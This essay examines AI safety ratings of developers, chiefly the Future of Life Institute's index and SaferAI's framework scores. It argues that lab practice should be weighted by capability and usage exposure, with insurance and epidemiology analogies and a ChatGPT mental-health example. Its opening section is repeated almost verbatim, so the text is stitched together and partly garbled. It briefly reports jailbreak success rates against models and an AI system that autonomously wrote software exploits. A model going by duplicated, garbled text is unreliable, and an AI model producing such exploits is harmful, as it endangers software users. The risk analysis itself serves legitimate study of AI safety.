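# Weighting an AI developer's safety practices by its capability and deployment scale

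## What do AI safety grades measure, and what do they leave out?

An AI safety rating is a published assessment of how responsibly a company develops and runs its AI systems. Since 2024, a few non-profits and one individual have issued such ratings, as letter grades or percentages, for companies that build general-purpose models. Raters look at the tests a company runs before it releases a model, the safeguards it puts around the model, who inside the company can stop a release, and how much the company tells the public.

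The broadest current rating is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute published the fourth edition in July 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3). The French company Mistral came last with an F (0.33).

Mistral's lower grade in that ranking does not necessarily mean it poses more risk than Anthropic, whose models can do far more, including far more harm. The institute's report describes Mythos, an Anthropic system that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser. Mythos also wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. When Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the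 public in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds.

Safety grades alone cannot show how much risk a lab contributes, because they cover only part of what determines it. They are meant to measure how well a lab tests, safeguards, secures and governs its models. Risk also depends on exposure, the opportunity for harm that those models create, which grows with what the models can do, how much people use them and how many people can get hold of them. A lab's risk here means the expected harm that passes through its own models, with the severity of each harm weighted by its likelihood, regardless of whether another lab's model would have done the same harm anyway. Hygiene inspections have the same limit, since a passable kitchen that serves ten thousand meals a day can make more people ill than a filthy one that serves twenty.

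A frontier lab has models at or near the highest capability available, while a laggard's best model trails by months or more. The institute's table has a frontier lab at the top and a laggard at the bottom, so a lab's rank for conduct may not match how much danger it poses.

### How the index is built

The institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which it sorts into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the access that outside testers get.
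- Current Harms (9) combines scores on safety benchmarks with privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the policies in which companies set out which dangers they watch for and what they will do about them.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
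- Information Sharing (10) covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They then gave the evidence to seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Oxford governance scholar Robert Trager. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. Nobody told them how much each indicator should count within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall result.

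| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave reviewers evidence that they lacked for the other four companies. Careful companies may also be more willing to answer. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a low score can reflect either or both. The institute also cannot check what companies report about themselves, and it has too little public information to grade how well they protect their models from theft.

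Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, although Governance has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten. If reviewers give equal weight to the indicators within a domain, one governance indicator affects the overall score two and a half times as much as one information-sharing indicator. These weights are not based on the amount of harm at stake. In Existential Safety, the domain concerned with the largest harms, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Anthropic's lead over Mistral is much wider in Governance, where it got a B against an F, and in Information Sharing, where it got a B+ against a D-. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophe should see the companies as closer together, and worse, than their overall scores suggest.

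The institute has also long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One indicator reflects this view by recording whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Readers who reject that call will want to discount the indicator, but it is one of ten in its domain and cannot explain a gap of more than two points between first place and last.

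### Where capability comes in

Capability helps decide which companies the institute grades. It consulted Arena, a public leaderboard of models, on 11 April 2026, and looked for companies that keep investing in frontier systems. It also required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had dropped out of the top ten by then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of the company's sustained investment in advanced research.

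Once a company is included, its capability has no formal role in its grade. Reviewers used grading scales with absolute standards, which the institute chose so that expectations stay the same "regardless of company size or geography". There is a good case for this, because a lab can't excuse the lack of a whistleblower policy by pointing out that it is small, or earn an A just by doing better than poor competitors. Changes between editions are also easier to interpret. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and user numbers can't explain either change because they don't count toward the grades.

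The drawback of a uniform scale is that it penalizes the same omission equally at every lab. Suppose two labs skip a test of whether their models can help someone build a biological weapon, and one model is near the frontier while the other is two years behind it. The first lab's omission is clearly more dangerous, though the second's still matters because without the test nobody knows for certain what its model can do.

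The grades partly reflect how widely a developer's products are used, because they count past incidents. Reviewers marked down OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides. They also cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and reports that people had used xAI's Grok to produce sexual images of minors. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will generate more such cases than one with few users, even if the two are equally safe in any single conversation. But the incident record is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so with even weights it would account for about 2 per cent of the overall score.

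By contrast, the four benchmark indicators in the same domain measure how a model performs on a fixed set of test questions, so the results are the same whether ten people use the model or a billion.

Reviewers may also adjust for capability informally. In a comment on the Future of Life Institute's web page for the index, Russell complained that companies had abandoned promises to release systems only with safeguards suited to the systems' capability levels. A reviewer who thinks this way might hold a frontier lab to a stricter standard than a laggard, regardless of the grading scale. The institute leaves the weights to reviewers and keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. Anyone who multiplies the grades by exposure afterwards may count part of the adjustment twice.

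### Two other ratings

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the risk-management non-profit SaferAI scored only the safety policies that twelve companies published after the 2024 summit in Seoul. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

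These scores don't account for company size either. An earlier version of SaferAI's ratings counted all public documents, but the group dropped that method partly because large companies publish more, which could have tilted the results in their favour. One effect is that G42, an Emirati company well behind the frontier, scored 24%, above Google DeepMind at 20%. (The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's policy.) The two scores rate the companies' documents, not how much risk each company contributes.

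Safety grades may not describe what a company does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can promise more than it does. xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety documentation, although its policy committed it to sharing evaluation results. Under Stelling and colleagues' criteria, a company also earns marks for having a commitment, so it could set its danger thresholds far too high and still get the marks for having thresholds.

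The third rating, AI Lab Watch, is no longer maintained. Zach Stein-Perlman launched it in 2024 as an unfunded one-person project and last updated it in September 2025. It gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta a point ahead. The Future of Life Institute also rates Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute count research output and model documentation as well as written policy. That explanation is reasonable, but it means there is no agreed score for practice quality to combine with other measures.

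In the discussion that followed the launch of AI Lab Watch, one reader objected to its deployment criteria, which included measures such as verifying who a lab's customers are. A lab that releases open weights, which anyone can download, cannot consistently impose such checks. The reader added that the measures would not be worthwhile for models that pose little risk, and that the scorecard should require a credible plan to adopt them once models become powerful. Stein-Perlman largely agreed, and wrote that the deployment criteria mostly did not work well for labs behind the frontier.

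Another commenter warned that the scorecard compared labs with one another, so a lab could rank first and still cause a catastrophe. I find this hard to dispute.

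## What do AI safety grades measure, and what do they leave out?

An AI safety rating is a published assessment of how responsibly a company develops and runs its AI systems. Since 2024, a handful of non-profits and one individual have issued such ratings as letter grades or percentages. They cover the companies that build general-purpose models, known as labs or developers. Raters look at what tests a lab runs before it releases a model, what safeguards it puts around the model, who inside the lab can stop a release, and how much the lab tells the public.

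The broadest current rating is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition came out in July 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, came first with a C+ (2.66, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3). The French company Mistral came last with an F (0.33).

Mistral's lower grade may not mean that it poses more risk than Anthropic, because Anthropic's models can do far more than Mistral's, including far more harm. The institute's report describes Mythos, an Anthropic system that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. Mythos also wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public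 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds.

AI safety grades are meant to measure the quality of a lab's practices, meaning how well it tests, safeguards, secures and governs its models. They leave out exposure, which is how much opportunity for harm those models create. Exposure grows with what the models can do, how much people use them and how many people can get access to them. The risk a lab contributes depends on both practice quality and exposure, so the grades alone cannot determine it. Risk here means the expected harm that passes through the lab's own models, with the likelihood of each harm weighted by its severity, whether or not another lab's model would have caused the same harm. Hygiene inspections have the same limit, since a passable kitchen that serves ten thousand meals a day can make more people ill than a filthy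 one that serves twenty.

A frontier lab has models at or near the highest capability available, while a laggard's best model trails by months or more. The institute's table has a frontier lab at the top and a laggard at the bottom, so ranking developers by danger instead of conduct could produce quite a different order.

### How the index is built

The institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which it sorts into six domains:

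- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the access that outside testers get.
- Current Harms (9) combines scores on safety benchmarks with privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers the policies in which companies set out which dangers they watch for and what they will do about them.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
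- Governance and Accountability (4) covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10) covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They then gave this material to seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Oxford governance scholar Robert Trager. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. Nobody told them how much each indicator should count within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall result.

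| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave reviewers evidence that they lacked for the other four companies. Careful companies may also be more willing to answer. The institute says it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a low score can reflect either or both. It also cannot check what companies report about themselves, and it has too little public information to grade their spending on protecting models from theft.

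Each of the six domains counts equally toward the overall score, although Governance has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten. If reviewers spread their attention evenly within each domain, one governance indicator affects the score two and a half times as much as one information indicator. The weights aren't tied to how much harm is at stake. In Existential Safety, the domain concerned with the largest harms, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Anthropic's lead over Mistral is much wider in Governance (B against F) and Information Sharing (B+ against D-). A reader concerned mainly with catastrophe would therefore find the companies closer together, and worse, than the overall scores suggest.

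The institute has also long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Readers who reject that call will want to discount the indicator, but it is one of ten in its domain and cannot explain the gap of more than two points between first place and last.

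### Where capability comes in

The institute chooses which companies to grade partly by capability. It consulted Arena, a public leaderboard of models, on 11 April 2026, and looked for companies that keep investing in frontier systems. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company had kept investing in advanced research.

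Once a company is included, its capability has no formal role in its grade. Reviewers used grading scales with absolute standards, which the institute chose so that expectations stay the same "regardless of company size or geography". There is a good case for this, because a lab cannot use its small size to excuse the lack of a whistleblower policy or earn an A just by doing better than weak competitors. Changes between editions are also easier to interpret. Readers can rule out a change in market share as the cause of Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth or xAI's fall from fourth to seventh.

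The drawback of a uniform scale is that it penalizes the same omission equally at every lab. Suppose two labs skip a test of whether their models can help someone build a biological weapon. Both lose the same marks, but if one model is at the frontier and the other is two years behind it, the first lab's omission is plainly more dangerous. The second lab's omission still matters, since without the test nobody knows for certain what its model can do.

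The grades partly reflect how widely a developer's products are used, because they take past incidents into account. Reviewers marked down OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides. They also cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and reports that people had used xAI's Grok to produce sexual images of minors. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will generate more such cases than one with few users, even if the two are equally safe in any single conversation. But the incident record is only one of nine indicators in one of six domains. If all domains and indicators were weighted equally, it would account for about 2 per cent of the overall score.

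By contrast, the four safety benchmark indicators in the same domain measure how a model performs on a fixed set of test questions, so the results are the same whether ten people use the model or a billion.

Reviewers may also adjust for capability on their own. In a comment on the Future of Life Institute's web page for the index, Russell complained that companies had backed away from promises to release systems only with safeguards suited to the systems' capability levels. A reviewer who thinks this way might hold a frontier lab to a stricter standard than a less advanced one, even on a uniform scale. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because the institute leaves the weights to reviewers and keeps their individual grades confidential. Anyone who later multiplies the grades by exposure may therefore count part of the adjustment twice.

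### Two other ratings

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, takes a narrower approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2026) scores only the safety policies that twelve companies published after the 2024 Seoul summit. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

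Company size plays no part in these scores either. An earlier version of SaferAI's ratings counted all public documents, but the group dropped that method partly because companies differ so much in how much they publish, which could have tilted the results towards the large ones. As a result, G42, an Emirati company well behind the frontier, could score 24%, above Google DeepMind at 20%. (SaferAI had helped to write G42's policy, as the paper discloses.) Because the scores rate only each company's policy document, they don't show that G42 contributes about as much risk as Google DeepMind.

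The grades may not describe what a company does, since, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, it can promise more than it delivers. xAI's policy committed it to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The criteria also reward having a commitment whatever its quality, so a company could set its danger thresholds far too high and still get the marks for having thresholds.

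The other rating, AI Lab Watch, is no longer maintained. Zach Stein-Perlman launched it in 2024 as an unfunded one-person project and last updated it in September 2025. Its scores for Google DeepMind and Meta differed sharply from SaferAI's. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since AI Lab Watch also counted things like research output and model cards. That explanation is reasonable, but it means there is no agreed score for the quality of a developer's safety practices that one could look up and combine with other measures.

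In the discussion that followed the launch of AI Lab Watch, one reader objected to its deployment criteria, which included measures such as verifying who a lab's customers are. A lab that releases open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters, cannot consistently impose such checks. The reader added that the measures would not be worthwhile for models that pose little risk, and that labs should be graded on whether they have a credible plan to adopt them once models become powerful. Stein-Perlman largely agreed, and wrote that the deployment criteria mostly did not work well for labs behind the frontier.

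Another commenter warned that because the scorecard compared labs with one another, a lab could rank first and still cause a catastrophe.

When Stein-Perlman announced a rebuilt version of the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers, though he thought them much better than nothing, and that he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. A reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The same question applies to every rating in this field. None of these scores is measured in units of harm, so a lab with half the score of another is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

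### Is there a rating that counts exposure?

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. (Trager, a co-author, later joined the Future of Life Institute's panel.) The memo observes that scholars tend to study each company's processes separately, while "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively". Labs also classify risks in different and sometimes incompatible ways, which makes it hard to work out how much each developer adds to the total. The memo calls for methods of analysing those contributions, and for assessments that consider who will use a model and in what surroundings, as well as what it can do.

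As of December 2026, a search found no published rating that gives each company an exposure-weighted score. Some ratings score models individually. The AI security company Gray Swan, for example, tries to talk models out of their safeguards and publishes how often a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the rate for help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. By that measure, an attempt is about four times as likely to succeed against the Google DeepMind model, but the OpenAI model would still give way more often in total if it faced five times as many attempts.

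The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs a dashboard that also compares models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score of any frontier model on the dashboard's risk index when it was released, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, comes closest to measuring what safety grades leave out. Its monitoring platform, introduced in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, tracks models from 15 developers for four kinds of danger: cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Each model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and Concordia AI counts a model among the riskiest if no other model is both more capable and less safe. It also publishes a Risk Index for each kind of danger. In the first report, for the third quarter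 of 2025, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low Risk Indices in all four, although they were among the most capable models. Grok's index for loss of control rose sharply.

That result is some evidence that accounting for capability need not push the frontier labs to the top of a risk table, because better safeguards can offset greater capability. But it is more than a year old, and the field changes quickly. In August 2026, a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. The comparison is also still between models, and none of the ten findings weights a model by its number of users, the computing power used to run it or the terms of its release.

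## Why multiply practice by exposure?

Concordia AI's index compares models on safety and capability together. Extending that idea to whole labs, and bringing in how much people use their models, takes an argument with four premises:

1. A model causes harm when an opportunity for harm meets a failure to prevent it. Somebody asks for help with a cyberattack, for example, and the safeguards let the request through.
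2. A lab's practices govern how often those failures happen.
3. Capability, use and availability govern how many opportunities arise and how much damage each could do.
4. Without opportunities there is no harm, and without failures there is none either, so expected harm is closer to a product of the two than to either alone.

As a formula:

**risk contributed = failure rate per unit of use × volume of use × severity that the model's capability allows**

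A unit of use can be a conversation, a task or an hour of an agent's work, as long as the failure rate and the volume of use are based on the same unit. Availability has no separate term because wider release has its effect mostly by raising the volume of use and, where it removes safeguards, the failure rate.

Suppose a large lab's model handles a billion conversations a week and fails dangerously in one of every million, causing 1,000 failures. A small lab's model handles 10 million conversations a week and fails dangerously in 20 of every million, causing 200. The small lab's model fails twenty times as often per conversation but causes a fifth as many failures. If the large lab's model is also more capable, so that each failure does three times the damage, it causes fifteen times as much harm as the small lab's.

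Part of the reason is ordinary risk management. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about SaferAI's ratings, proposes that companies state how much risk they accept as probability multiplied by severity. In its example, two people argue over a scenario that could kill more than a million people. One of them thinks it is 5% likely, which implies an expected toll of more than 50,000 deaths. The post argues that a company implicitly picks a number for the risk it accepts whenever it decides which capabilities are too dangerous to release.

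Premise 2 is the easiest to doubt. Ratings cover things like whistleblower policies and lobbying, which are only indirectly related to any particular failure. According to the same post, SaferAI left internal governance out of an early version of its ratings because it influences everything else they measured and might be counted twice. In the formula, governance matters only where it changes the failure rate or the decision to release. A lab's practice deficit, the gap between its score and the maximum, is therefore a rough proxy for its failure rate.

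Practice and exposure also overlap. A lab that decides not to release a dangerous model has probably done the safest thing it could, and that decision also lowers its volume in the formula. Raising the lab's practice score for restraint and then multiplying by its low volume rewards the same decision twice.

### Why a product and not a sum?

Multiplying a score for bad practice by a score for exposure gives zero when nobody runs the model, including its own developer. This is appropriate because such a model does no harm, however bad the developer's practices are. Adding the two scores would still penalize the developer for those practices.

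Adding practice and exposure also wrongly implies that good practice can cancel out a large deployment. Better safeguards might cut a failure rate from two in a million to one in a million, which halves the harm, but the remaining harm still grows with every new user.

Whether to multiply or add practice and exposure affects where to spend money on safety. Caputo and colleagues imagine a $500,000 safeguard that cuts the dangerous help people can extract from a model by 10% (both numbers are arbitrary). In the example above, it would prevent 100 failures a week at the large lab and 20 at the small one. If practice and exposure were added instead, the same improvement in practice would count equally at both labs.

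The simple product can misstate total harm because it multiplies averages. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are dangerous. A failure does 1,000 units of harm in those and one unit in the rest. The lab concentrates its safeguards on the dangerous conversations, so the model fails in 0.1% of them and 1% of the others. The total harm is about 11,000 units, but multiplying the average failure rate by the average severity and the number of conversations gives about 20,000. The product would instead be too low if failures were concentrated in the dangerous conversations, as they might be when skilled attackers focus their efforts there. The remedy is to apply the formula separately to each kind of harm and then add the results.

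Risk also depends on who the users are. A thousand conversations with trained chemists who intend to kill people are more dangerous than a thousand with curious teenagers. A lab could include this in its estimates of failure and severity, but it would need to know what malicious groups are capable of. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments are better placed to find out.

Multiplying practice by exposure also assumes that harm grows with use, which is false for some dangers, such as the theft of a model that hardly anyone uses.

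### Precedents in other fields

Planners who deal with floods and earthquakes often write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Hazard is the chance of the event, exposure is the value of what stands in its path, and vulnerability is the share of that value the event would destroy. (Exposure in this sense is closest to a model's volume of use.) Take a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year, and houses worth $200,000 each:

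- A town has 1,000 flimsy houses that would lose half their value. Its expected loss is 0.01 × $200 million × 0.5, or $1 million a year.
- A city has 20,000 sturdier houses that would lose a tenth of their value. Its expected loss is 0.01 × $4 billion × 0.1, or $4 million a year.

The city's expected loss is still four times as high, even though its houses are five times as resistant. The UN's disaster risk office defines risk more loosely, as a function of these factors and a community's capacity to cope, so multiplying them is a simplification even in the field that made the formula familiar.

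The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose similarly argued in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that many people at small risk can produce more cases of disease than a few people at high risk. In one of his examples, mothers under 30 had a 0.7 in 1,000 chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, while mothers of 45 and over had a chance of about 35 in 1,000. But the younger mothers had 78% of all births, and they had about half of the affected babies, compared with about 2% for the oldest group.

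Rose argued that doctors who treat only the high-risk minority leave most of the disease untouched. By the same logic, a regulator who pursued only the labs with the worst grades could miss most of the harm. The analogy is imperfect because Rose counted cases of the same condition, while one AI failure can be a thousand times worse than another.

Workers' compensation, the insurance that American employers buy against injuries to their staff, comes closest to the formula. The basic premium is the class rate × payroll in hundreds of dollars × an experience modifier. The class rate reflects how dangerous the job is, so it is much higher for roofers than for clerks. The modifier compares the employer's past claims with those of similar firms, and 1.0 is average.

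| Roofing firm | Class rate per $100 | Payroll | Modifier | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and careful | $10 | $10 million | 0.8 | $800,000 |
| Small and careless | $10 | $500,000 | 1.5 | $75,000 |

(The figures are invented.) The careful firm pays about half as much per dollar of payroll but more than ten times as much in total. People don't take its larger bill as a sign of carelessness, because they can see the modifier separately. An exposure-weighted score for AI labs should keep the practice score visible for the same reason.

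The workers' compensation modifier is based on actual injuries, while AI safety grades are based mostly on documents. The calculation also keeps the modifier closer to 1.0 for small employers, because one accident or a lucky year is weak evidence of how safe a firm with ten workers is. AI labs have no comparable claims record, especially for catastrophes, so the evidence behind the practice term in an AI version would be much weaker. Bank regulators also scale requirements with size, by imposing capital surcharges on the largest banks.

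Some safety regulators limit the failure rate but not the amount of activity. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At exactly that limit, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year can expect one such failure a century, while a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year can expect one every 10,000 years. Both fleets meet the standard, but the larger one contributes a hundred times as much risk.

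Aviation engineers can estimate failure rates from long experience. Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for AI still highly unreliable, and advise companies to base decisions mainly on what their models can do, using risk estimates to help set capability limits. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues borrow methods from nuclear power and aerospace but ask assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities.

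Multiplying the three factors compounds their errors. If each factor could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 when all the errors point the same way, and typically by about seven when they are independent. An exposure-weighted score can therefore distinguish labs that differ a hundredfold, but not labs that differ by half.

### A worked case: ChatGPT users in distress

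The best public figures for illustrating the multiplication are about mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Those percentages therefore represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively. Some people belong to both groups, so the two numbers should not be added.

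OpenAI has since reported more users but doesn't appear to have published newer rates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, put weekly users above 900 million and gave no new rate. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) was still multiplying the 2025 rate by that number. OpenAI's latest reported count is 1.2 billion. Holding the rates constant, which is an assumption, gives:

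| Date | Weekly users | Possible suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) | Possible psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million | 1.2 million | 560,000 |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 1.35 million | 630,000 |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.8 million | 840,000 |

The user count and the rates are both uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a study that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. If a sixth of the 1.2 billion users were duplicates, the 1.8 million would fall to 1.5 million. The rates are even less certain, because rare conditions are hard to detect without false alarms. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, those errors would account for a third of the 0.15%.

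A service a hundredth the size of ChatGPT would need rates a hundred times as high to match these counts. In October 2025, such a service would have had 8 million weekly users, and 15% of them would have had to show signs of suicidal planning and 7% signs of psychosis or mania. Rates that high seem implausible for a general-purpose chatbot, however badly its developer ran it.

These figures count users in distress, though, not harms the model caused. Most of these people were probably distressed before they turned to ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped some of them. Any product with a billion users will have many who are suicidal. In the formula, the 1.2 million is a count of opportunities for harm, and it is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI is careful. The practice term covers how the model responds to these users.

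OpenAI has published reductions in its rate of bad responses but not the rate itself in everyday use, so the rates here are hypothetical. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week. A service with 8 million users and the same mix of people would have only 12,000 users showing signs of suicidal planning, so it would have to respond badly to all of them to match ChatGPT's total. If ChatGPT's rate were 2%, the smaller service could not match its total.

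A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so if one lab fails 1% of the time, a rival's rate can be at most a hundred times higher. The difference in how much their services are used has no such limit. If that difference is large enough, the bigger service will cause more harm however careless its rival is, at least for harms that occur one conversation at a time.

Practice still matters a great deal within a single large service. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 changes cut unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Weekly users grew by half over the next fourteen months. If nothing else changed, the number of these responses would still have fallen by almost half, since 0.35 × 1.5 is about 0.53. ChatGPT would need nearly 2.3 billion weekly users for the number to return to its earlier level.

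Later figures are harder to put into the formula. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in difficult tests involving suicide and self-harm over a long conversation, but it doesn't give the starting rate. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% safe to 60%, which would cut failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three quarters. Developers who want credit for better practice should publish the failure rate before and after.

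The definition of a failure is also open to dispute. OpenAI measured responses against its own guidelines, and the clinicians it hired to judge those responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A response that meets a company's standard can still leave someone in danger. NPR reported on a 29-year-old woman who confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. The chatbot had recommended a crisis line to her. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to a trained human, which these tools do not provide.

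### Adding up the labs

Another reason to multiply is that society bears the risk from all labs at once, as Caputo and colleagues point out. Expected harms can be added across labs to show how much danger the public faces, provided that every lab's figure uses the same unit, but letter grades such as C+ and F can't.

Without a total, a regulator who assesses each system alone can miss how large their combined risk is. To illustrate how a regulator might sort systems by risk, the memo supposes that a 1% chance of serious harm could be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. If six labs each have one system with a 1% chance, every system passes. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes serious harm is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%, which is above the 5% that would be unacceptable for a single system. With ten labs, it is about 9.6%.

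A regulator who wanted to reduce the total risk would need to know which labs contributed most of it. If all the labs contributed equally, each would have to improve by the same amount. If one lab accounted for most of the risk because far more people used its models, even a modest improvement at that lab could reduce the total more than perfect conduct at several of the others.

Even accurate figures for every lab might not capture the total risk. According to the memo, different companies' systems might interact and cause harms that nobody foresaw, and assessing each lab on its own would miss them.

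## How should a lab's capability count?

The formula for risk contributed includes capability only in the severity term, because a stronger model's failures can do more damage. But capability can also raise the failure rate, because a stronger model may be harder to make safe. If so, a lab that trains a stronger model and changes nothing else would have more failures as well as worse ones.

### Safety may cost more as models improve

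Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the effect on the failure rate into an equation. They imagine labs that race to build a powerful AI system and split their computing power between performance and safety. Each lab's safety is:

**s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)**

- s is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster. If s is 99, the odds are 99 to 1 and the risk is 1%.
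- X is the lab's safety effort, in computing power.
- p is the performance of its system.
- A is how productive safety work is in general.
- α is how strongly safety responds to effort. At 0.5, four times the effort doubles the odds.
- θ is how much harder safety gets as performance rises. At 1, doubling performance halves the odds.

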